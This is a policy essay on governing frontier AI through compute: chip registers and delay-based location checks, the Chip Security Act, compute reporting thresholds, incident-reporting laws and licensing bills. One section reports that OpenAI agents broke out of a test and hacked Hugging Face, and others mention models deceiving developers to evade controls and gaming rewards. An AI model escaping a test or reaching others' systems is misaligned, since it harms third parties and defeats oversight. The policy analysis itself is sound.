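The register is also easy to cheat. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, told Transformer that smugglers usually work through a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia. The company imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. The register would still list the chips at the company's address.

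Inspectors can catch this if they arrive in time, and they don't have to count everything. Suppose a data centre has registered 10,000 chips and secretly sold 500. An inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. The chance of finding at least one missing is:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

If the owner had sold only 50 chips, the same inspection would have about a 26% chance of finding a gap.

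This calculation assumes that the inspector can recognise the right chip. In one American case, the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and swapped labels, according to the Washington Examiner. Video inspections are cheaper but easier to stage, and IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that a dishonest owner could use AI to fake the footage. A better test is for the chip to prove its identity electronically, which many modern AI chips can do.

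The number of available staff would limit a large inspection programme. The Congressional Budget Office, in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), expects the bill to require ten more BIS employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. These employees would write rules, handle licences, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. Their listed duties do not include visiting data centres abroad, so the estimate makes most sense if companies do the checking.

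### Measuring distance with a signal

Software can check a chip's location more often than an inspector can. The leading method, delay-based location verification (or a ping check), uses trusted computers, called landmark servers, at known locations.

A landmark server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the signature. The server confirms that the signature belongs to that chip and measures how long the exchange took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

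Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and equipment along the way adds delay. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light does through fibre, so a very cautious official would allow for 1,500 km.

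Suppose the server is in Kuala Lumpur and the owner has declared the chip to be in Malaysia. The nearest part of southern China is roughly 1,900 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 19 milliseconds over fibre. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules China out. A reply after 25 milliseconds proves very little, because the chip could be in China or in Malaysia on a slow connection. The official would then try other servers. One quick reply to a server far enough from China would show that the chip is not there. If the replies to all the servers are slow, the official has reason to investigate.

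The method is harder to use near borders. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to show that a chip is not in China, and ordinary network delays could easily take that long.

Delay-based checks are less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. Dorsey (2026) explains in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that a cheat can slow a signal down but cannot speed it up, so interference enlarges the area where the chip could be and makes the chip more suspicious. CSIS reports that critics think a state could fool the system with proxies or artificial delays. Dorsey has the stronger argument as long as officials treat the result as a maximum distance. The critics would be right about a system that relied on internet addresses or treated its best guess as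 the chip's actual location. The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret, because another machine with a copy of the key could answer for the chip.

A smuggler's simpler option is to keep the chip offline. IAPS notes that the method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when many disappear. CSIS adds that some legitimate data centres have no outside connection and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. A chip that doesn't respond therefore hasn't necessarily been smuggled. IAPS suggests using signals as a first check, followed by a video or site inspection when something looks wrong. This is sensible, but it requires a register of the chips expected to respond and inspectors to investigate when they don't.

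### Tests on real chips

Developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund gives the accuracy as about 50 miles (80 km), while Dorsey says only that the method can identify the country. Neither reports how many chips the developers tested, how often the result was wrong or whether anyone tried to cheat. By the formula above, a limit of 80 km requires a round trip of 0.8 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign. That may be possible with a server nearby, but 80 km is optimistic as a worldwide figure. Identifying the country is usually enough for export controls.

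Two people told Reuters that Google's parent company uses a similar method to locate its AI chips across its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. However, Google is tracking its own chips, so it has no reason to falsify their locations.

The cost estimates are low but inconsistent. IAPS estimates that setting up a software system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. CSIS gives a similar figure for the software alone, then adds $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers. The higher figure is probably closer to the cost of a worldwide system. At the Action Fund's values, $12.5 million is the price of only 250 to 350 smuggled chips.

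### Nvidia's own tracker

Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025 as an optional service to help customers monitor their chips' power use, temperature and faults. According to TechInformed, it could also estimate which country a chip was in, partly from how long the chip took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the software was free to all customers with recent Nvidia data-centre chips.

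On 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive was due to testify in Congress, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to use the tool. The Commerce Department could then audit which chips they have and where. Nvidia also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool currently covers more than 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 was enough for about a million.

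This is the quickest tracking measure to follow the November scandal, and it didn't require a law. But Nvidia chooses which customers it applies to and could drop it. The announcement covers cloud companies, while the routes that C4ADS and Grunewald describe also run through universities, distributors and shell companies. A distributor that plans to resell its chips secretly would be very unlikely to install the software.

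### What needs a new chip

Older chips are harder to track securely. Fleet Intelligence runs on three generations of Nvidia chips (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin), but Nvidia offers attestation, the signed proof that a chip is genuine and unaltered, only on the newer two. The demonstrations suggest that the H100, a Hopper chip, can sign a reply too, so Nvidia might be able to add attestation to it with an update. For now, a location report from an H100 in Nvidia's service is easier to doubt than one from a newer chip.

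Some ideas require changes to the chip itself. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists built-in satellite positioning and geofencing, which limits what a chip can do outside a permitted area. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) considers limiting how many AI chips someone can connect together, which would make it harder to build a training cluster from smuggled chips. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, plans to go further next year. According to Infobae, his proposal would require advanced chips to have an operating licence and verify it before connecting.

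Foster's version could make a stolen chip useless, whereas ping checks only show where a chip is, but it would be much harder to build. CSIS estimates that companies typically need two to three years to take a major design change from concept through testing. Cost is a smaller obstacle than this delay. CSIS puts the cost of designing a leading AI chip at more than $500 million, but that covers the whole chip, and designers spend most of it on each new generation anyway. If a government wanted a new hardware feature after a crisis in early 2027, chips with that feature would be unlikely to go on sale before 2029 or 2030, and chips sold until then would lack it.

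### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the US Senate in May 2025. The bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days from passage to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. Licensed exporters would also have had to report credible evidence that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or showed signs of tampering.

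Later versions gave officials more time. Representative Bill Huizenga circulated a draft, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), in August 2025. In June 2026 he offered a fuller version, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the yearly defence law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Deadlines in the table run from the day the law passes unless otherwise stated.

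| | May 2025 bill | August 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to Congress | None before the first requirement | None before the first requirement | 210 days |
| Proposed rule | None | None | 270 days |
| First requirement | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years, then yearly for three years |
| Stronger mechanisms | Compulsory within 2 years of the study, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Compulsory within 2 years of the study, if Commerce identifies any | Optional, within 2 years of the study |

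The August draft was visibly unfinished, since it would have required Commerce to report the results of its study a year before the deadline for doing the study.

The later versions also define tracking more broadly. Under the June amendment, an exporter could satisfy the law with site audits, inventories, ping checks or another method that Commerce accepts. An American company that keeps secure control of its chips abroad could instead certify that it still has them all. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies, so it might accept a certificate from Microsoft but require ping checks from a reseller in Malaysia.

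Congressional leaders have agreed to put a version in this year's NDAA. Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December that it would require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", and that the bills had changed little in the final talks. Leaders had not yet released the text, so its deadlines could still differ from those in the June amendment.

The inventory option makes a one-year deadline much more realistic, because companies can count chips without new technology. It also weakens the law, because if Commerce accepts an owner's own count, a dishonest owner can lie just as on a paper register. Much of the law's value will depend on which exporters Commerce requires to use stronger methods.

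The June amendment has other limits. It does not apply to chips inside the United States. Commerce could waive its requirements, with 30 days' notice to Congress, if they burdened American competitiveness too much and further conditions were met. Although BIS can normally issue export rules without seeking comments first, the amendment requires Commerce to publish a proposal and consult widely. Companies could use that process to fix problems in the rule, but also to delay it.

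No version of the act requires kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The Action Fund is wrong, however, that the act "explicitly forbids" them. The clause it quotes means only that the act does not direct Commerce to require them, and the June amendment leaves Commerce's other powers unchanged. The original bill had no such clause and directed officials to study ways to change how illegally obtained chips work, so the fear of kill switches had some basis in the early text.

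Every version of the bill lets Commerce verify where exported chips are and keep a record of each chip's location and current user. That may be the bill's most useful power for a government that wants a chip register. The Action Fund also plays down the government's access to location data, saying the data would stay with companies unless they had a problem to report.

### Is the technology ready?

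In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill, saying its requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable. But Foster told MIT Technology Review that in technical discussions Nvidia's representatives said they could certainly do it, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. The Action Fund quotes an earlier Nvidia statement that software-based location checks were "technically feasible to develop".

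Now that Nvidia has decided to require Fleet Intelligence, it is more reasonable to object that tracking is untested than that it is impossible. The tool helps willing customers manage 100,000 chips, but that doesn't show it can find chips whose owners want to hide them. Supporters answer that lawmakers can't wait for a worldwide trial if the industry refuses to run one. A reasonable compromise would be to start with one high-risk region, publish the error rates and then expand. The June amendment would allow this because Commerce could vary the method by region.

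CSIS also reports the objection that six months is too short because a major design change takes years. That objection was never strong against ping checks, which need only software, and the original bill allowed software and physical methods as well as hardware. A one-year deadline and an inventory option weaken it further. It is still a good argument against requiring Foster's licence checks on the same schedule.

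Critics also worry about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could compromise the systems that rely on the chips. The Action Fund replies that ping checks would use channels that already carry data about the chips. Both can be right, because using an existing channel avoids new hardware but gives attackers another reason to target that channel. The risk would be much greater if the channel could also switch chips off.

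Foreign customers may not want American equipment that reports its location. Industry executives expect compulsory tracking to discourage export deals, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in a chip made for the Chinese market, though Nvidia denied it had any. Supporters think tracking would increase sales, because Washington could allow more exports to countries where it now fears smuggling. The June amendment asks Commerce to recommend where it could relax controls for tracked chips, but does not require it to relax any. Buyers outside China now have few alternatives to American designs, so lost sales are a more serious risk for the 2030s than for next year.

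Even perfect tracking would not reveal who uses a chip. As CSIS points out, a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. The November rule on rented chips addresses that problem separately.

### How soon each method could start

If the president signs the June version in late December 2026, Commerce's plan would be due to Congress in July 2027, its proposed rule in September and its final rule in December. The dates in the table are estimates based on those deadlines and the technical limits.

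| Method | Chips already sold | New chips | Likely start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register or inventory | Only if owners declare them or sellers hand over old records | Yes | Within months, using existing powers; a wider duty in late 2027 or 2028 |
| Physical inspection | Yes, where officials know the site and the host country agrees | Yes | Already possible on a small scale; regular inspections from 2028 |
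| Ping checks | Only if the owner connects the chip and installs the software | Yes, as a condition of sale | Already running for some customers; a legal duty in late 2027 or 2028 |
| New hardware checks | No | Only in later designs | About 2030 |

The legal dates could slip. The register of radioactive sources arrived more than three years after the law that required it, even though regulators already knew who the owners were. But BIS could probably act before Congress does by making ping checks a condition of new export licences, at least for the countries where the November rule now requires a licence.

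Officials have little direct power over chips that are already abroad, since the bill's main duty applies when a chip is exported or transferred. They could still put pressure on legitimate owners who want more chips. For example, a data centre in Thailand that wants 5,000 new chips might agree to install tracking software on its existing 5,000 to get them. This would not work on a smuggler who has already sold the chips and closed the company, so investigators would still need shipping records and informants to trace smuggled chips.

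At recent growth rates, two years of chip sales make up most of the world's compute, so chips sold before tracking began would become a minority within about two years. If ping checks became compulsory for exports at the end of 2027, most computing power on American chips abroad could be tracked in some form by the end of 2029. New hardware checks that started in 2030 would cover a similar share by around 2032.

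## What can reporting rules based on computing power do, and how soon?

Chip tracking can show that 100,000 chips are in a building in Texas, but not what they are computing or for whom. The simplest way for officials to find out is to make companies tell them. Existing laws and proposals use four kinds of report.

| Subject of the report | Who files it | Who receives it (example) | What officials can do with it |
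|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Model developer | US Commerce Department, under the 2023 executive order | Ask for test results and prepare for a more capable model |
| Large data centre | Owner of the chips | Commerce, under the same order | Look for clusters whose users have reported nothing |
| Cloud customer's identity | Cloud company | Commerce, under a rule it proposed in January 2024 | Find out who is really renting the chips |
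| Safety incident | Model developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | Warn others, investigate and change the rules |

Reports from developers and cloud companies are more useful together because officials can check one against the other. Suppose a cloud company reports that it has rented 100,000 chips to one customer for two months, and the customer has reported no training run. Officials then know which customer to question. Tax authorities do the same when they compare a worker's tax return with the employer's records. A rule that covers only developers depends on their honesty. Cloud companies already hold a second set of records, since OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware.

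### How long a reportable run takes

Suppose a developer wants to reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its peak.

100,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

The same cluster passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in just under three days. A run of 10^27 operations would take it more than nine months, so a developer would want more chips. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI put the minimum for such a run at 200,000 chips.

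A reporting rule has to cover planned runs. If developers reported each quarter only on what they had already done, officials could learn about a 29-day run two months after it ended.

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute, but only roughly. Transformer cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. If an H100 is about three times as good, as You says, GPT-4 took about 2.7 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU threshold and below the American one, even if the estimate is off by a factor of two. For a model closer to a threshold, an error that large could put the estimate on the wrong side. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates for the company's Claude models have typically been too high. He has the real figures,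 but regulators would get them only through a duty to report.

### The executive order of October 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act.

The White House could move this quickly partly because the order itself set provisional thresholds. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They had to describe current and planned training, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. Owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

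The cluster threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, and the order did not specify the number format. The 100,000 H100s in the example reach about 9.9 × 10^19 on 16-bit numbers, just under the threshold, but about twice that on 8-bit numbers. The owner could therefore have argued either way about whether to report.

On 29 January 2024, a day after the deadline, the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from developers. That September, BIS proposed a permanent rule, which it expected to cover at most about 15 companies. They would have reported every quarter, including on training they planned for the next six months. BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked the order that day.

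The reporting duty took three months to start, lasted just under a year and ended in a day. It is hard to tell whether it worked, because Commerce published little about what it received. Probably no model released in that period had used 10^26 operations, so most of the useful information would have concerned plans. Some critics argued that Congress never meant the Defense Production Act for this purpose, but no court ruled on the question.

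After a crisis, a president could probably restore the duty within three months if the act was in force, because the order's text and the BIS proposal are available to copy. But the next president could revoke the duty just as easily.

### The laws now in force or due

Statutes are harder to remove. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares three American state laws that all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits serious risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a wider consensus on requiring such frameworks, despite the federal government's opposition to state regulation.

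| Law | Compute threshold | Adopted | Duties start | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | June 2024 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | 19 December 2025, amended March 2026 | January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours |
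| Illinois, SB 315 | Closely follows California | 6 July 2026 | Audits from 2028 | Yearly independent audits |

IAPP's *The new frontier* gives the adoption dates for California and New York, and Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* gives the incident deadlines. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* gives the start dates for New York and for the Illinois audits.

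EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It must then assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold.

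California imposes some duties on anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, and further duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Master of Something's *The AI Regulation Map*. New York's law was originally quite different, but an amendment brought it into line with California's. Illinois copied the framework and added audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the three states coordinated on purpose, with each adding a piece.

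California's duties began 94 days after the governor signed the law, close to the 90 days in the executive order. By contrast, CIRCIA's duty to report cyber incidents still hasn't started after more than four and a half years. The AI laws cover a handful of developers that already know what they are training, and none of the laws needs a shared database. New York's amendment became law within about two months of its introduction because legislators were mostly adopting another state's text. None of these measures followed an AI disaster, so they are better evidence of how long implementation takes than of how a legislature would act in a crisis.

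Light duties also met less resistance. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that the Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, though other technology groups opposed it. The bill covers only the very largest developers, who apparently don't expect it to cost them much. This fits the prediction that cheap measures are easier to pass than expensive ones.

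The state laws are also weak. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that California and New York require developers to disclose what their models can do, but regulators there can't halt a release or demand particular precautions. California's fine is at most $1 million per violation, while under the EU's 3% limit a developer with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The article also criticises the EU law, because it requires companies to reduce risks without specifying by how much.

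Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends the Californian approach as a way to gather evidence. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early or leave the public exposed if they wait. Under SB 53, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while officials check their claims. This argument is a good reason to start with reporting, as long as the reports include the events officials most need to know about.

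### What counts as an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, which had been in force for six months, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting incidents. Three of its four kinds of reportable incident require a death, an injury or the harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone can easily fall outside all four. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law,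 now says that Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed Wiener's broader bill in 2024.

A rule requiring developers to report any unauthorised access by an AI agent to someone else's systems would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Because so few developers would file, the rule is less likely to produce the flood of trivial reports that CIRCIA's critics feared.

A California state report of 16 November, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends requiring more kinds of incident report. It also recommends shortening the deadline for critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts on them, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Legislators return on 7 December.

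A shorter deadline helps only if the company notices the incident. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 publicly known AI incidents from 2020 onwards. The companies' own monitoring had detected only 24 (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts revealed the rest. There was no evidence of a formal report for 83% of the incidents serious enough for the EU's reporting rule.

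The second figure doesn't mean that 83% of companies broke the law, because the sample starts four years before the EU adopted its Act, and the software searched for keywords in public accounts, so it would have missed a confidential report. The 5% is probably too low, because a problem that a company finds and fixes quietly may never enter a public database. But outsiders clearly find many incidents, and a state that accepts reports only from developers would hear about those late or not at all. Whistleblower protections, which SB 53 already includes, and a public reporting channel would help.

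### Does 10^26 still identify the frontier?

According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Many used far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an account of the article by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. In 2025, Epoch AI had already estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, than the model before it.

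The Californian law may still cover Anthropic. A company must publish a safety framework if even one of its models is above the threshold. But the duties to publish a report on each new model and to disclose critical incidents apply only to models above the threshold, so the law could cover a company but not its best product. The EU's lower threshold may still cover these models, since Kaplan does not say how many used less than 10^25.

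Better algorithms are the main reason. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If that rate had held since Biden signed his order, a model that needed 10^26 operations in October 2023 would have needed far fewer three years later:

10^26 ÷ 6^3 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23

A start-up with 1,000 of the chips in the example could do that in about 13 days. The estimate depends heavily on the rate, though. Barnett's range of 3 to 60 times a year gives a three-year gain of between 27-fold and 216,000-fold. The top of that range is hard to believe over three years, but even at the bottom, the threshold would no longer mark the same level of ability.

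Lowering the threshold creates a different risk, that the rules will cover too many companies and models. In October, the technology investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft federal bill from Anthropic that defined frontier models by a 10^25 threshold, saying it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) also warns that a broad definition would burden fairly harmless models.

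Sacks is right about the direction, because each year chips get cheaper and more companies can afford 10^25 operations. But a higher threshold would miss more of the models that Kaplan describes. There may no longer be a single threshold that includes every frontier model and leaves out every start-up.

Part of the disagreement is about the threshold's purpose. If legislators want to know about every model with a given dangerous ability, such as helping someone attack a hospital's network, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, and it will cover more companies each year. To get early warning of new abilities, they need to watch only the leading developers, and the threshold can move with the computing power those developers use. The state laws set one fixed threshold and don't specify which aim it serves.

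### Proposed repairs

The 2023 order let the Commerce Department revise the order's definitions, and the European Commission can amend its 10^25 FLOP threshold without a new Act. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and the legislature must pass them. An agency that can act alone can more easily keep up with algorithmic progress, but someone still has to choose the new threshold, and Sacks's objection applies to each reduction.

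AEI argues that transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a fair argument for letting companies write their own safety frameworks. It applies less well to the threshold that determines which companies must write one, because the threshold is itself a detailed rule and is quickly becoming outdated.

**Company size.** A revenue or spending threshold doesn't depend on algorithms. Officials can check it from company accounts, and it leaves out small start-ups. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, reserved its full licensing scheme for companies with very large revenue and AI spending, according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. California's revenue test only narrows its compute test, so a rich company whose models all stayed below 10^26 would have no duties. Legislators could fix this by making either test sufficient. Revenue alone would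 miss a new company that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing yet, so spending is the better measure.

Regulating models by what they can do would be more direct than regulating them by computing power, but choosing a measure is difficult. Last month OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training (lower is better). A researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote in a personal capacity that pretraining loss was a much better guide than compute alone because it also reflects gains in efficiency. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes this view but adds that companies' scores are hard to compare because their data and methods of splitting up text differ.

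Kaplan's reply is that loss misses what happens afterwards. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for solving problems, which can make it much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with capability measured on Anthropic's internal version of an index from Epoch AI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
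| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, the most capable of the four models. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure, or respond to a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to pursue rewards in unintended ways. Compute is a better measure than loss in one respect, because SB 53 counts the operations used in reinforcement learning as well as in pretraining.

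Instead of a compute threshold, Kaplan would use several measures, including benchmarks of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and outside auditors based at the company. These would probably identify dangerous models more accurately than any compute threshold. However, officials can test a model only once it exists, while a developer can report planned compute before training starts.

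**Data-centre reports.** A cluster's size doesn't depend on how efficient its users' algorithms are. The 100,000 chips in the example can do about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year, either in a single run or in 126 runs of 10^25 operations each. A report on the data centre would cover both cases but wouldn't show which was happening. It would also miss the start-up with 1,000 chips. However, it would identify the places where most frontier work can happen, and only a few companies would have to file.

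Officials could also ask what the chips are used for. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how the company allocates compute and how much of its research is done by AI. The Californian recommendations would require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, they would also let the state cap that amount. A cap would go well beyond reporting, but officials would need the reported figures to enforce it.

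These repairs would take different amounts of time. After a crisis in early 2027, a president could require reports on clusters within about 90 days, as Biden did, and use developers' spending to decide which of them must report. A state could change SB 53's incident definition in one legislative session. Capability tests would take longer, because officials would first have to agree on the tests and hire people to run them. Until then, officials could use training compute to decide which developers to question first, and they could have the power to add a company whose models turned out to be more capable than that compute suggested.

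## What would it take to license frontier AI development?

Licensing is stricter than reporting because a developer must wait for approval and may be refused. OpenAI publicly supported licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS, but the federal government later turned against such rules. Since the incidents of 2026, licensing has returned to Congress in several quite different forms.

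### Clusters, training runs and releases

| Licence | Who applies | What officials can refuse | Role of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | Owner of the chips | Running a data centre above a set size | The thing officials control |
| Training | Model developer | A planned training run | The thing officials control, and the threshold for applying |
| Release | Model developer | Selling or using a finished model | Only the threshold for applying |

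Suppose a developer wants to rent 100,000 H100s for the 29 days it takes to reach 10^26 operations. Under a cluster licence, the data centre's owner would need approval to run it, perhaps on condition that the owner turned away customers without a training licence. The developer would apply for a training licence before the 29 days began, or for a release licence after they ended.

The first two are compute governance proper, because officials decide who may use a large number of chips and for what. A release licence uses compute only to decide who is covered. One example is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to submit them for government testing before release, and hand over code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's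 *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If Congress replaced the compute threshold with a spending threshold, the rest of the bill would work the same way.

The main federal bills of late 2026 also focus on models rather than clusters. The closest proposal to a direct limit is California's proposed cap on compute for automated AI research, which Wiblin wants in force within three to nine months.

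Release licences don't cover models before they are released. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, involved an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A training licence would have applied, but officials would have had to judge the model before it existed. A law can partly close the gap in release licensing by requiring approval before a company uses a new model internally.

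### What a licensing body needs before it can refuse anyone

Licensing frontier AI development first needs a statute, because existing laws give officials no clear power to forbid a domestic training run. The statute, or rules made under it, must settle who has to apply, what counts as safe, who evaluates safety, where a refused company can appeal, and what happens to a company that ignores the decision.

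The July 2026 version of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced, addresses each of these. It licenses the private "independent verification organisations" that the largest developers must hire to assess them, but not the developers themselves.

The July bill covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The verification duty applies only to those that also had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them, even though the compute threshold needs to fall as algorithms improve.

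The bill would require a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, which it defines using the same casualty and damage figures as California's SB 53. Each verifier would propose its own tests for the Commerce Department to approve. This lets methods improve without a new law, but two verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, which would give a company that was refused a strong case on appeal.

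In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that a rule requiring tests before release is only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. It adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch.

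The law also has to say what happens when the evaluators are late. If developers can't proceed without a decision, an understaffed office can hold up the whole industry, but if approval is automatic after the deadline, a developer can get a license just by waiting.

The July bill would fine developers up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). At that rate, a single violation lasting a year would cost a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue $365 million, or 0.7% of revenue, which it might accept as a cost of doing business. Fines for defying an emergency order would be up to ten times as high, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

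Much of this work can happen at once. These are rough estimates:

| Step | Time needed | Can start |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who must apply | None if the statute does it, otherwise 6 months | At signature |
| Penalties and appeals | None if the statute sets them | At signature |
| Safety standards | 12 months | At signature |
| Hiring or approving evaluators | 12 months | At signature |
| First decisions | 3 months | When standards and evaluators are ready |

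The steps take 33 months (6 + 12 + 12 + 3) if done one after another. That falls to 15 months (12 + 3) if the statute settles who must apply and the agency recruits evaluators while it writes the standards. Evaluators could practise in the meantime on models that companies share voluntarily. The July bill allows only 180 days for its main rules, though it requires the ordinary procedure of proposal and public comment. Agencies have often missed such deadlines, so 15 months is close to the best case.

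### Three bills

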